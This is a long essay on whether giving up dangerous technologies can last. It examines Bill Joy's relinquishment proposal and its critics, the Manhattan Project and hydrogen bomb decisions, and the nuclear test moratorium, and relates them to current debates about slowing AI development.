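# Can giving up advanced AI or robotics last? Evidence from past moratoria, the Manhattan Project and AI

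## Bill Joy's proposal and the objection that someone will build it anyway

Technological relinquishment is a decision not to develop a technology that people could develop. The computer scientist Bill Joy made the best-known modern case for it in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He argued that humanity should give up the most dangerous parts of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) because they might lead to human extinction. The standing objection is that this would be futile because if one country, company or laboratory declines to build something, another will build it anyway.

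The same objection now comes up in the debate about artificial intelligence. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to make a deliberate slowdown possible. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure from competitors not to slow down alone. If the objection to Joy always holds, such an effort is wasted. But governments and scientists have tried to hold back several technologies since the Second World War, and the objection can be checked against those cases.

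### What Joy proposed

Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and he had spent his career building the technology that now worried him. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots and thought intelligent machines were close. Joy came to agree about the timing. He estimated that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which seemed to him enough for an intelligent robot. From there, he thought, it was a small step to a robot that could copy itself.

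Joy thought self-replication separated these technologies from the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. A bomb explodes only once, but a robot, an engineered microbe or a molecule-sized machine that copies itself can become many, so a single accident or malicious release might be enough for a catastrophe. He also thought far more people would be able to cause one. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large-scale work. He expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which small groups or even individuals would have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later took up the same worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which gives the example of do-it-yourself biology tools that might let anybody with basic training kill millions.

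The features that made Joy want to give these technologies up also make them hard to give up. If knowledge is enough to build them, an enormous number of people have to choose not to. Companies were also developing the new technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories.

Joy considered two other responses to the danger. One was to settle space, but this would leave most people behind, and the settlers might take the danger with them. The other was to build defences, such as the protective nanomachines that the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had suggested as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy feared that such a system could attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he concluded. He meant limiting the development of technologies that are too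 dangerous, if necessary by not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, refuse to work on means of mass destruction, and report violations even if they suffered for it. He wanted states to agree on what to give up and to accept checks on whether they had complied. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and the 1993 treaty against chemical weapons. Joy thought the United States had acted from self-interest, because the weapons took great effort to invent but were easy to copy, and developing them would have armed its enemies.

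Joy acknowledged that it would be difficult to verify that parties to an agreement were keeping it. The harder it is to tell forbidden work from permitted work, the harder verification becomes. In 1945 the military and commercial uses of nuclear technology were fairly easy to separate, and anyone with instruments could measure the radioactivity from a test. The uses of robotics, genetics and nanotechnology are harder to separate. Joy therefore wanted checks like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as physical sites. He also wanted new protections for intellectual property so that openness would be acceptable to companies, and he expected strong resistance.

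Joy wrote of "certain kinds of knowledge" but left the choice of which to give up to a future agreement. Much of the dispute that followed came from readers who made that choice for him, usually by assuming he meant whole fields.

### Relinquishment, moratorium and pacing

People often use "stop", "pause" and "slow down" interchangeably. A relinquishment is a decision not to develop a technology, or a defined part of it, with no set date for resuming. A moratorium, or pause, is a temporary halt that ends on a date, on a condition or by a new decision. Pacing means slowing development without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. The AI employees' statement of July 2026 is about pacing. Its signatories want to be able to brake if they have to, but they don't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*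 points out.

The distinction between a moratorium and a relinquishment affects how to judge a case. A moratorium that scientists lift after a year because they have agreed on safety rules has succeeded, while a relinquishment that collapses after a year has failed. Length alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a restraint was sustained. It also matters whether the restraint ended by choice or by breach, and how many of those able to build the technology it covered. A thirty-year ban among countries that could never have built the technology achieves little. A restraint can also fail while its treaty stays in force for decades, if one member defects, meaning it continues the work, openly or secretly, while others hold back.

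### The early replies

Kurzweil, whose forecasts had prompted Joy's concerns, agreed with him about the danger but rejected his remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) gave three reasons why nobody could give up a field as broad as nanotechnology. First, a long trend towards smaller devices leads to it, and many separate projects are pursuing it. Second, the economic rewards are so large that refusing them would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". Third, a ban would drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would have the expertise.

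Yet Kurzweil was willing to relinquish a good deal, provided the restrictions were drawn narrowly enough. He endorsed a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute under which researchers would not build machines able to replicate in a natural environment. He also liked a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which a device holds no copying instructions and has to fetch them from a secure central server. He wanted these measures backed by regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance. He wrote that he and Joy differed on how narrow the restrictions should be. Joy had never specified this, so they may have disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest.

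Kurzweil offered computer viruses as a reassuring example. They also copy themselves, but he estimated that the damage they do is less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. He granted that they do not usually kill anyone, but argued that people would respond far more vigorously to something that did. The comparison is still weak. Defences against computer viruses improved because people survived many attacks and could learn from them, while Joy was worried about cases in which the first failure would leave no chance to improve the defences.

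Max More, a philosopher and leading figure in the Extropy Institute, a group that favoured using technology to transcend human limits, was much harsher. In the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called global relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He argued that six billion people would never agree to it, and that humanity had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. He expected coercion to produce authoritarian control that still failed to achieve its purpose. Even Kurzweil's narrow version, he argued, would restrain only those who agreed to it. More concluded from the same dangers that open societies should instead speed up, because only the most advanced knowledge would protect them from those who refused to hold back. He also argued that relinquishment would lead to deaths, since billions of people suffer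 from diseases that the forbidden research might cure.

More conceded that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it could greatly reduce the chance of extinction with little sacrifice. But he put its chance of success at practically zero, and most of his case against Joy depends on that estimate. The only historical failure he cited to support it was the spread of nuclear weapons.

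Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, argued against relinquishment in MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) on the grounds that people cannot foresee what a technology will do. This objection applies even if no rival or outlaw would build the technology. Engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of an expensive processor, and the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, to save money on machines for contractors. Both succeeded because they let people share information, which was not the aim. Even now, nobody can say whether cars have been good for society on balance. Anyone choosing in advance which technologies to forgo is therefore guessing, and Dertouzos preferred to wait for evidence of danger and stay ready to stop.

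Kurzweil wrote in to object to Dertouzos's argument, although both thought Joy was wrong. They agreed on little else in the exchange that followed, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. Kurzweil thought the unpredictability was irrelevant because we don't need to foresee every use of biotechnology to see the danger when every college laboratory can make a self-replicating pathogen. That seems right. A policy of stopping once the danger is imminent also works only if stopping is still possible at that point, and Joy feared that the breakthrough might come suddenly and that a race, once begun, would be very hard to end.

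John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid argued in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001) that Joy and many of his critics shared a tunnel vision, predicting a technology's future without considering how courts, consumers, regulators and protesters would shape it. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer had predicted household atomic power and uranium-powered cars. As late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. Genetically modified crops looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but then met regulation in Europe, protests in India and boycotts in Asia. The company that licensed StarLink, a modified corn, earned less than $1 million from it and faced costs of hundreds of millions after it turned up where it should not have been.

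Brown and Duguid added that self-replication is never autonomous, because an organism or a machine copies itself only in surroundings that support it. People can change those surroundings, as they did with sanitary codes against disease. Joy had looked to the consciences of individual scientists for restraint, while Brown and Duguid looked to institutions, including ones that did not yet exist. They hoped people would act on warnings like Joy's and so keep them from coming true.

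Their examples support something weaker than relinquishment. According to Joy, more than half of the world's soybeans already carried spliced genes in 2000, so the protests were slowing and redirecting a technology in wide use. Their closest example of relinquishment is Monsanto's suspension of research on sterile seeds, which was only a very small part of genetic engineering. They also underestimated the pace of progress, judging computer science almost as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old, a level machines have since reached. But they did show that a confident forecast that a technology must arrive is poor evidence that it will, which bears directly on the objection that someone will build it anyway.

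### Three claims in one objection

"Someone will build it anyway" can mean that discovery is inevitable, that competition forces development, or that bans only move the work to less careful people. People shift between these claims, as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, does in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from data and computation, and also that authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones stopped. Only the second argument depends on rivals, so it would lose its force if authoritarian countries could be brought to stop.

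The case for inevitability rests mainly on simultaneous invention. Kelly (2010) reasons that if independent inventors keep arriving at the same device at the same time, a rerun of history would produce much the same inventions in much the same order. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, apply this argument to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They cite the process for smelting aluminium, which an American and a Frenchman each discovered in 1886, and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the same day. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model of GPT-4's level became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They write that people can delay technological development but not stop it.

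These cases show that removing one inventor changes little. They are much weaker evidence of what happens when all the inventors hold back, because nobody had asked Bell or Gray to stop. A list of things invented twice also cannot include anything people could have invented but did not.

Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent exceptions. They say nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal and gas do the same job. They treat human cloning as a harder case, and answer that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge and has been feasible for only about a generation. With these allowances, their claim is only that people will build whatever brings quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. That claim is about competition, and the structure of the "tech tree" does little to support it. Luke Drago, the co-founder of another AI company, rejects the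 essay's determinism altogether. In *Technocalvinism*, he argues that people can choose which technologies to advance ahead of others.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives the most careful version of the inevitability claim, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom argues that neglecting a line of research does not prevent this, because general progress opens an indirect route or makes the neglected one so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He says the conjecture could be false if some capability is physically possible but too difficult ever to reach, or if people could develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. Joy was asking for the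 second of these. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not mean using it.

The conjecture has no deadline, so a fifty-year restraint could not refute it, and it is no argument against such a restraint. The practical version of the claim is that people build valuable things soon after they become feasible. A good counterexample to that version would be a capability that people knew to be feasible and valuable, that had no good substitute, and that nobody developed for several decades while the science around it advanced.

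The competition claim is different in that the competitors themselves may want to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in this position. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players would most like to continue while the other stops. Their second choice is for both to stop, their third is for both to continue, and their last is to stop alone. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue even though both would prefer a joint stop.

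The competition claim depends on that ranking. If a technology is as dangerous to its owner as to anyone else, a player may prefer a joint stop even to going on alone, and then needs only assurance that the other has stopped, which verification can supply. If stopping alone would do a player little harm, it doesn't need even that assurance, and this is how Joy understood the American decision on biological weapons. The claim would therefore be weaker if a capable country or company had stopped while a rival was free to continue, and had stayed stopped without serious loss, or if rivals had stopped together and kept to it. It would also be weaker if a project had carried on after its rival dropped out, since something other than competition must then have been driving the work. Joy thought the atomic bomb was such a project, because the physicists continued after Germany's surrender.

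Kurzweil and More come closest to agreeing on the claim that bans move the work to worse hands. On this view, a ban does harm precisely because law-abiding people obey it. Kurzweil's version is in tension with his view that modern technology is deeply entangled, with each field depending on progress in many others. If so, a group in hiding, cut off from suppliers, colleagues and published results, ought to fall behind. How far behind depends on the technology. A hidden group would be at little disadvantage in building the weapons Joy imagined, which need only knowledge. Training the most capable AI models, like enriching uranium, has so far required specialised equipment as well as knowledge, in this case large numbers of specialised chips.

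Showing that a ban did harm requires evidence that the secret work went further, or was more reckless, than it would have been if everyone had been free to work openly. A secret programme alone proves only that someone broke the ban. Forbidden work that stayed small, slow or technically poor would count against the claim of harm, as would dangerous groups that never took up the work even though responsible groups had given it up.

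## The Manhattan Project: why the bomb was built despite the doubts

The United States set out to build an atomic bomb because its scientists feared that Germany would build one first, and it tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the bomb, and the arms race that followed could each have stopped at several points. At most of these points somebody proposed holding back, and the proposals failed for different reasons.

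### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about an atomic bomb before anyone knew how to make one. In 1933, as a refugee in England, he realised that if a neutron striking an atomic nucleus could knock out two more, each of those could do the same, and the chain reaction would release enormous energy. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists received the proposal coolly because secrecy in science was alien to them and they thought a chain reaction wouldn't work. They were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind.

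In January 1939 Szilard, now in New York, learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them, a process called fission. If each fission released more neutrons, uranium might sustain a chain reaction. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the question quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought it was cautious to play down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it was cautious to assume that a chain reaction would work.

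Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris reported in mid-March that fission releases neutrons. Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues at Columbia found the same thing independently. Szilard had written to Joliot in February about the need for secrecy and promised to follow up with a cable, but he had not yet sent it. Fermi had written two days after Szilard without mentioning secrecy. The Columbia physicists now asked the *Physical Review*, the main American journal, to hold their papers. Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, and a chain reaction depends on that number.

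At the end of March, Szilard and his friends sent a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington working on the same problem agreed to hold back. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. Only the French had not yet agreed.

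Joliot's group refused, and most of their reasons were sensible. They disliked secrecy on principle, and they expected nuclear power stations long before nuclear bombs. They needed money for reactor research and might not get it if others published first. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics department. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. They also expected the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union whatever anyone promised. Finally, an American press release misled them into thinking the secret was already out. The Washington group had seen only stray neutrons that appear some seconds after fission and cannot sustain a chain reaction.

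On 22 April the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. The French refusal to withhold results had undone a restraint that nearly everyone else had accepted. But withholding them would probably only have delayed the research, because Germans had discovered fission and could have made the same measurement themselves.

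A second attempt to keep fission research secret went much further. When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans carried on. The US government would not intervene, and an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. In spring 1940 Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few, which made it a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Szilard wanted the measurement kept secret. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, eventually persuaded him to withhold it. German physicists later mismeasured carbon's absorption and rejected it as a moderator. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough.

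Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. That element is plutonium, and Turner had unwittingly described the easiest route to a bomb. But in June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper on the first step of the same process by two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection. Protests came from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Authors whose papers the committee withheld would get credit later, with the original date. Within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled everything American journals printed on fission. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because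 so little new research was free to print.

Breit's plan succeeded partly because it protected authors' claims to priority and partly because France was falling to the German army as the letters went out. But it restricted only publication. American physicists kept their results from Germany while they and their British colleagues continued the research, so the censorship is an example of scientists keeping a secret together rather than giving up a technology.

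### The fear of a German bomb

In spring 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, concluded that people could separate enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions easily, to make a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Liverpool, took part in experiments that supported their conclusion. According to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government history, this work contributed to the 1941 British report that helped persuade the Americans to go ahead.

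Fear of Germany peaked in mid-1942, just as the Americans moved from research to production. That June Arthur Compton, who headed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, warned in a memo that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bombs were due. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German physicists were equally capable and had reached the same conclusions. They had, but Germany judged the task too large to complete during the war and thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed, so it gave up trying to build a bomb at about the time the Americans committed to building one. Compton also wanted a faster American programme, and his memo helped him argue for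 it.

It is hard to blame the scientists for starting, given what they knew. The Truthout essay *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* regrets most later American decisions on nuclear weapons but makes an exception for the decision to start. It argues that although the Allies would have done better, in hindsight, not to build the bomb, nobody could easily have justified that choice in 1940 or 1941.

The Manhattan Project needed hundreds of thousands of people, but only a small number were in a position to object to it. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, puts its cost at $2 billion, a little under 1 percent of US spending on the war, and its peak workforce at 125,310, in June 1944. Turnover was high, and he estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on it by August 1945. Most of them built and ran the plants at Oak Ridge in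 Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State that made uranium-235 and plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand at most. Most of the workforce did not know they were helping to build a bomb, according to the historian Alexandra Levy, quoted in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*

### Whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere

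At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set fire to the air. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains the reasoning. Nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere, and at a high enough temperature nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. If the bomb heated the air enough to start fusion, the energy released might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the world.

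Robert Oppenheimer, who was to direct Los Alamos, took the danger of igniting the atmosphere seriously enough to travel by train to Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan to discuss it. They decided that they needed more experiments to rule it out. Hans Bethe, who went on to head the theory division at Los Alamos, calculated that the explosion would be neither hot enough nor dense enough to ignite the atmosphere. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so his result still depended on theory at the time of the first test, Trinity, in July 1945.

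A classified 1946 report by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument against a bomb igniting the atmosphere. A fusion fire can spread only if the hot air produces energy faster than it loses it. Fusion heats the nuclei, which pass energy to the electrons around them. The electrons give off this energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The three physicists defined a safety factor as the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of production, so a fire dies out wherever the factor is above one. They deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react about as easily as their size allows. The safety factor fell as the temperature rose, but it stayed above one. They added that only bombs much larger than those under consideration could reach such temperatures. They still recommended further work because the argument was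 complicated and lacked experimental support. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the reaction and found it less likely than the report had assumed.

Joy wrote that a revised calculation had put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. The figure seems to come from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, in which it is the level of risk above which he would have halted the project. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a remark from the same period: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If Compton remembered correctly, the project's leaders would have stopped for this one danger, even with Germany as a rival. The calculations put the risk low enough to continue, so their willingness to stop was never tested. A small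 group of physicists decided how much risk to accept on behalf of everyone else.

### After the German threat had gone

The Allies learned only gradually that there was no German bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not rely on this while any real doubt remained. By June, the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, was telling congressmen about the race with Germany in the past tense. In November 1944, the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers following the Allied armies, captured documents in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later called them "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons (quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*).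 Goudsmit was less sure at the time, according to Wellerstein, and Groves was not satisfied until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the German laboratories and scientists.

Rotblat had come to Los Alamos with the British delegation to help deter Hitler from using a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls hearing Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing much of the fighting against Germany. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the accusations were invented, but they still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, the only scientist to leave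 Los Alamos because Germany had given up its project.

The question came up again when Germany surrendered in May 1945. According to Joy, some physicists felt that the work should perhaps stop, but Oppenheimer argued for continuing so that the United Nations, soon to be founded, would know that atomic weapons existed. In Chicago, where the laboratory had largely finished its part of the work, scientists turned to what the government would do with the bomb. In June, a committee of seven led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard sent the government a report. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason for building the weapon so quickly. They argued against dropping it on Japan without warning and proposed demonstrating it to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They thought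 a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for any agreement to control the bomb.

Franck and colleagues expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. They suggested preventing an arms race by either rationing uranium ore or accounting for every pound of it from the mine onwards, and insisted that no agreement would be enough without effective checks. But they did not propose giving up the bomb unilaterally. If international control proved impossible, they wanted the United States to delay revealing the weapon and use the time to increase its lead.

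The government asked four leading physicists, Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, for advice. They replied in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also said they had no special competence in political and military questions.

Szilard then tried to reach the president directly. His first petition asked for a flat refusal to use the bomb in the current phase of the war and attracted 59 signatures in Chicago (Szilard, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*). He softened it to win more support. The 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. It had 70 signatories, including Szilard. According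 to the Nuclear Museum's note on this petition, *Szilard Petition*, neither the president nor the Secretary of War saw it before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August. By then the bomb existed, and even the boldest critics inside the project were asking the government to restrict its use. Rotblat had already left, and nobody was organising a refusal to finish the bomb.

### Why nearly everyone stayed

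Rotblat discussed with colleagues why they kept working on the bomb, both before he left and long afterwards. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the theory was right. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all of these scientists had a social conscience but were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how their work was used. This is what the one man who left remembered forty years later, and he may have judged the others harshly.

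Archival evidence gives some support to the fear about careers. The file with Szilard's petition also holds lists that sort its signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and often note when their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that officials probably drew up the lists to retaliate.

Joy preferred to explain the project's continuation by momentum, because the first test was close. Spending figures make that vague explanation more concrete. In a reply to Wellerstein, Stan Norris posted monthly figures from the project's official history. By the end of 1944, when Rotblat left, the project had spent about $1.3 billion, roughly three-quarters of what it would spend by the end of August 1945. The plants were running, and finishing was cheap compared with what the government had already paid. Cancelling would have left it with nothing to show for the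 money, which would have tempted officials to continue even if only Germany had been losing the war.

The project gained a second purpose, defeating Japan, before it lost its first, countering a German bomb. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, Rotblat described how the idea of the bomb as a deterrent gradually gave way to the idea of using it to end the war quickly. Because the change was gradual, the people in charge never had to decide whether to continue without a German rival. Nobody had said in 1942 what should happen if Germany dropped out of the race, and because intelligence was uncertain, Groves could put off the question until the answer made little difference.

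Secrecy made it harder for workers and scientists to raise the same question. Most workers did not know about the bomb, so they could not object to it, and the scientists who did know could not discuss their doubts with outsiders. When Rotblat left, he could not explain why to the people most likely to follow him. Secrecy was much less effective at keeping the design from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the same British delegation as Rotblat, was passing details of it to Soviet intelligence.

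Of these explanations, the war with Japan probably best explains why the government continued the project, and secrecy best explains why scientists did not act together. Competition with another bomb programme explains why the project began but not why it continued after 1944, unless one counts the Soviet Union as a competitor, as Groves already did.

### The attempt at international control

After the war the United States offered to give up its monopoly on the bomb. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. Oppenheimer was its main intellectual influence. The report held that inspectors could not police national atomic programmes, because the same uranium and plants serve both power stations and bombs. The authority would therefore own the mines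 and run the dangerous plants, while countries kept harmless activities such as research with small reactors. This would make cheating easier to spot, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have warning and plants of their own.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto, and proposed that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks before discussing controls. The United States proposed to keep its bombs until the controls were working, and it tested two in the Pacific that July, during the talks. At the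 end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought that Baruch's sanctions doomed the plan, but that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it even without them. That seems likely, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the plan required him to open his territory and stop that work while the United States still had a stockpile. He would have had to trust Washington throughout the transition, while the Soviet version of the plan required Washington to trust Moscow. Neither side could check on the other well enough to make the first step safe.

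The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and at the early end of the Franck committee's forecast. The historian Houghton recounts that the discovery still shocked American intelligence.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test revived Teller's plan for a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". It would use a fission bomb to set off fusion in heavy forms of hydrogen, and its power had no obvious upper limit. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency now in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to build it as quickly as possible. The advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously recommended against an all-out effort. The majority said the country should never produce such a bomb, because it could become a weapon of genocide. In a separate statement, Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite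 other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the bomb. They thought the pledge might be enforceable without inspectors, since other countries would probably detect any test.

This was a real proposal to give up a technology, made by people who understood it and could have helped build it. Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950. By most accounts, his final meeting with his advisers lasted minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and when the advisers said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. Fermi and Bethe, who had both opposed the project, later worked on it at Los Alamos. The United States tested its first full hydrogen device in November 1952, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry.

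Truman was probably right that the Soviet Union would pursue a hydrogen bomb whatever the United States did. Soviet physicists had started work on one before his decision. Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness and carried on. But Oppenheimer's majority had argued that the American stock of fission bombs would be enough to retaliate with even if the Soviet Union did build the weapon. They had a point, since in the same month as the hydrogen test the United States exploded a fission bomb more than twenty times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. If they were right, the United States could have abstained alone without serious loss. Truman never tested that argument or tried the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had suggested, although the two powers suspended testing by mutual restraint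 only eight years later.

### How far the case supports the objection

The early history supports the view that discovery is hard to prevent. Teams in Paris and at Columbia measured the neutrons released by fission in the same month, so Szilard's secrecy could only have gained time. Construction was easier to prevent. Germany had the knowledge and decided against a bomb because of the cost. Britain had shown that a bomb was feasible, but much of its effort moved to America. If the United States had also declined in 1942, nobody would have had an atomic bomb by 1945. The Soviet Union would probably have built one eventually, but it would have had less reason to hurry without American plants to imitate, an American design to steal or proof from Hiroshima that the bomb worked.

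The people involved built the bomb even though some of them clearly foresaw an arms race, and this is the most troubling part of the case for anyone who hopes that warnings will be enough. But the conditions for restraint were very poor. A single state was working in secret, during a world war, without knowing how far its enemy had progressed. The enemy turned out to be far behind. A failure to stop under those conditions is weak evidence about what rivals can do in peacetime. The hydrogen bomb decision is better evidence for the competition claim, because Truman made it in peacetime, after hearing the arguments against it, and the Soviet Union really was working on the same weapon.

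Since 2024, people on both sides of the argument about a national AI project have invoked the Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running its own project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly everything a capable person can. In November 2025, President Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission compared its urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project. The mission is narrower than the programme the commission proposed, since it mainly applies AI to scientific research at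 government laboratories.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected China to see a drive for superintelligence as a bid for dominance, and to respond by racing or by sabotaging it. Large data centres are much harder to hide than Los Alamos was. Groves could build the bomb in secret because his enemy had stopped looking for a rival project. Several companies, however, are already developing frontier AI, and each knows that the others are doing so.

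The case for a national AI project usually assumes that China is racing towards the same goal. This assumption may be true, but it needs evidence about what China is building. Compton assumed the same about Germany in June 1942 without such evidence, at about the time Germany was deciding not to try to build a bomb.

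## The nuclear test moratorium and the limits on the spread of the bomb

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. The pause ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and set off more than 40 bombs in about two months. The limits that governments agreed on afterwards were narrower or took far longer to negotiate, but several have lasted for decades. A test ban doesn't remove existing weapons, but it restrains the development of new ones, because a country that cannot test a new design cannot be sure that it works.

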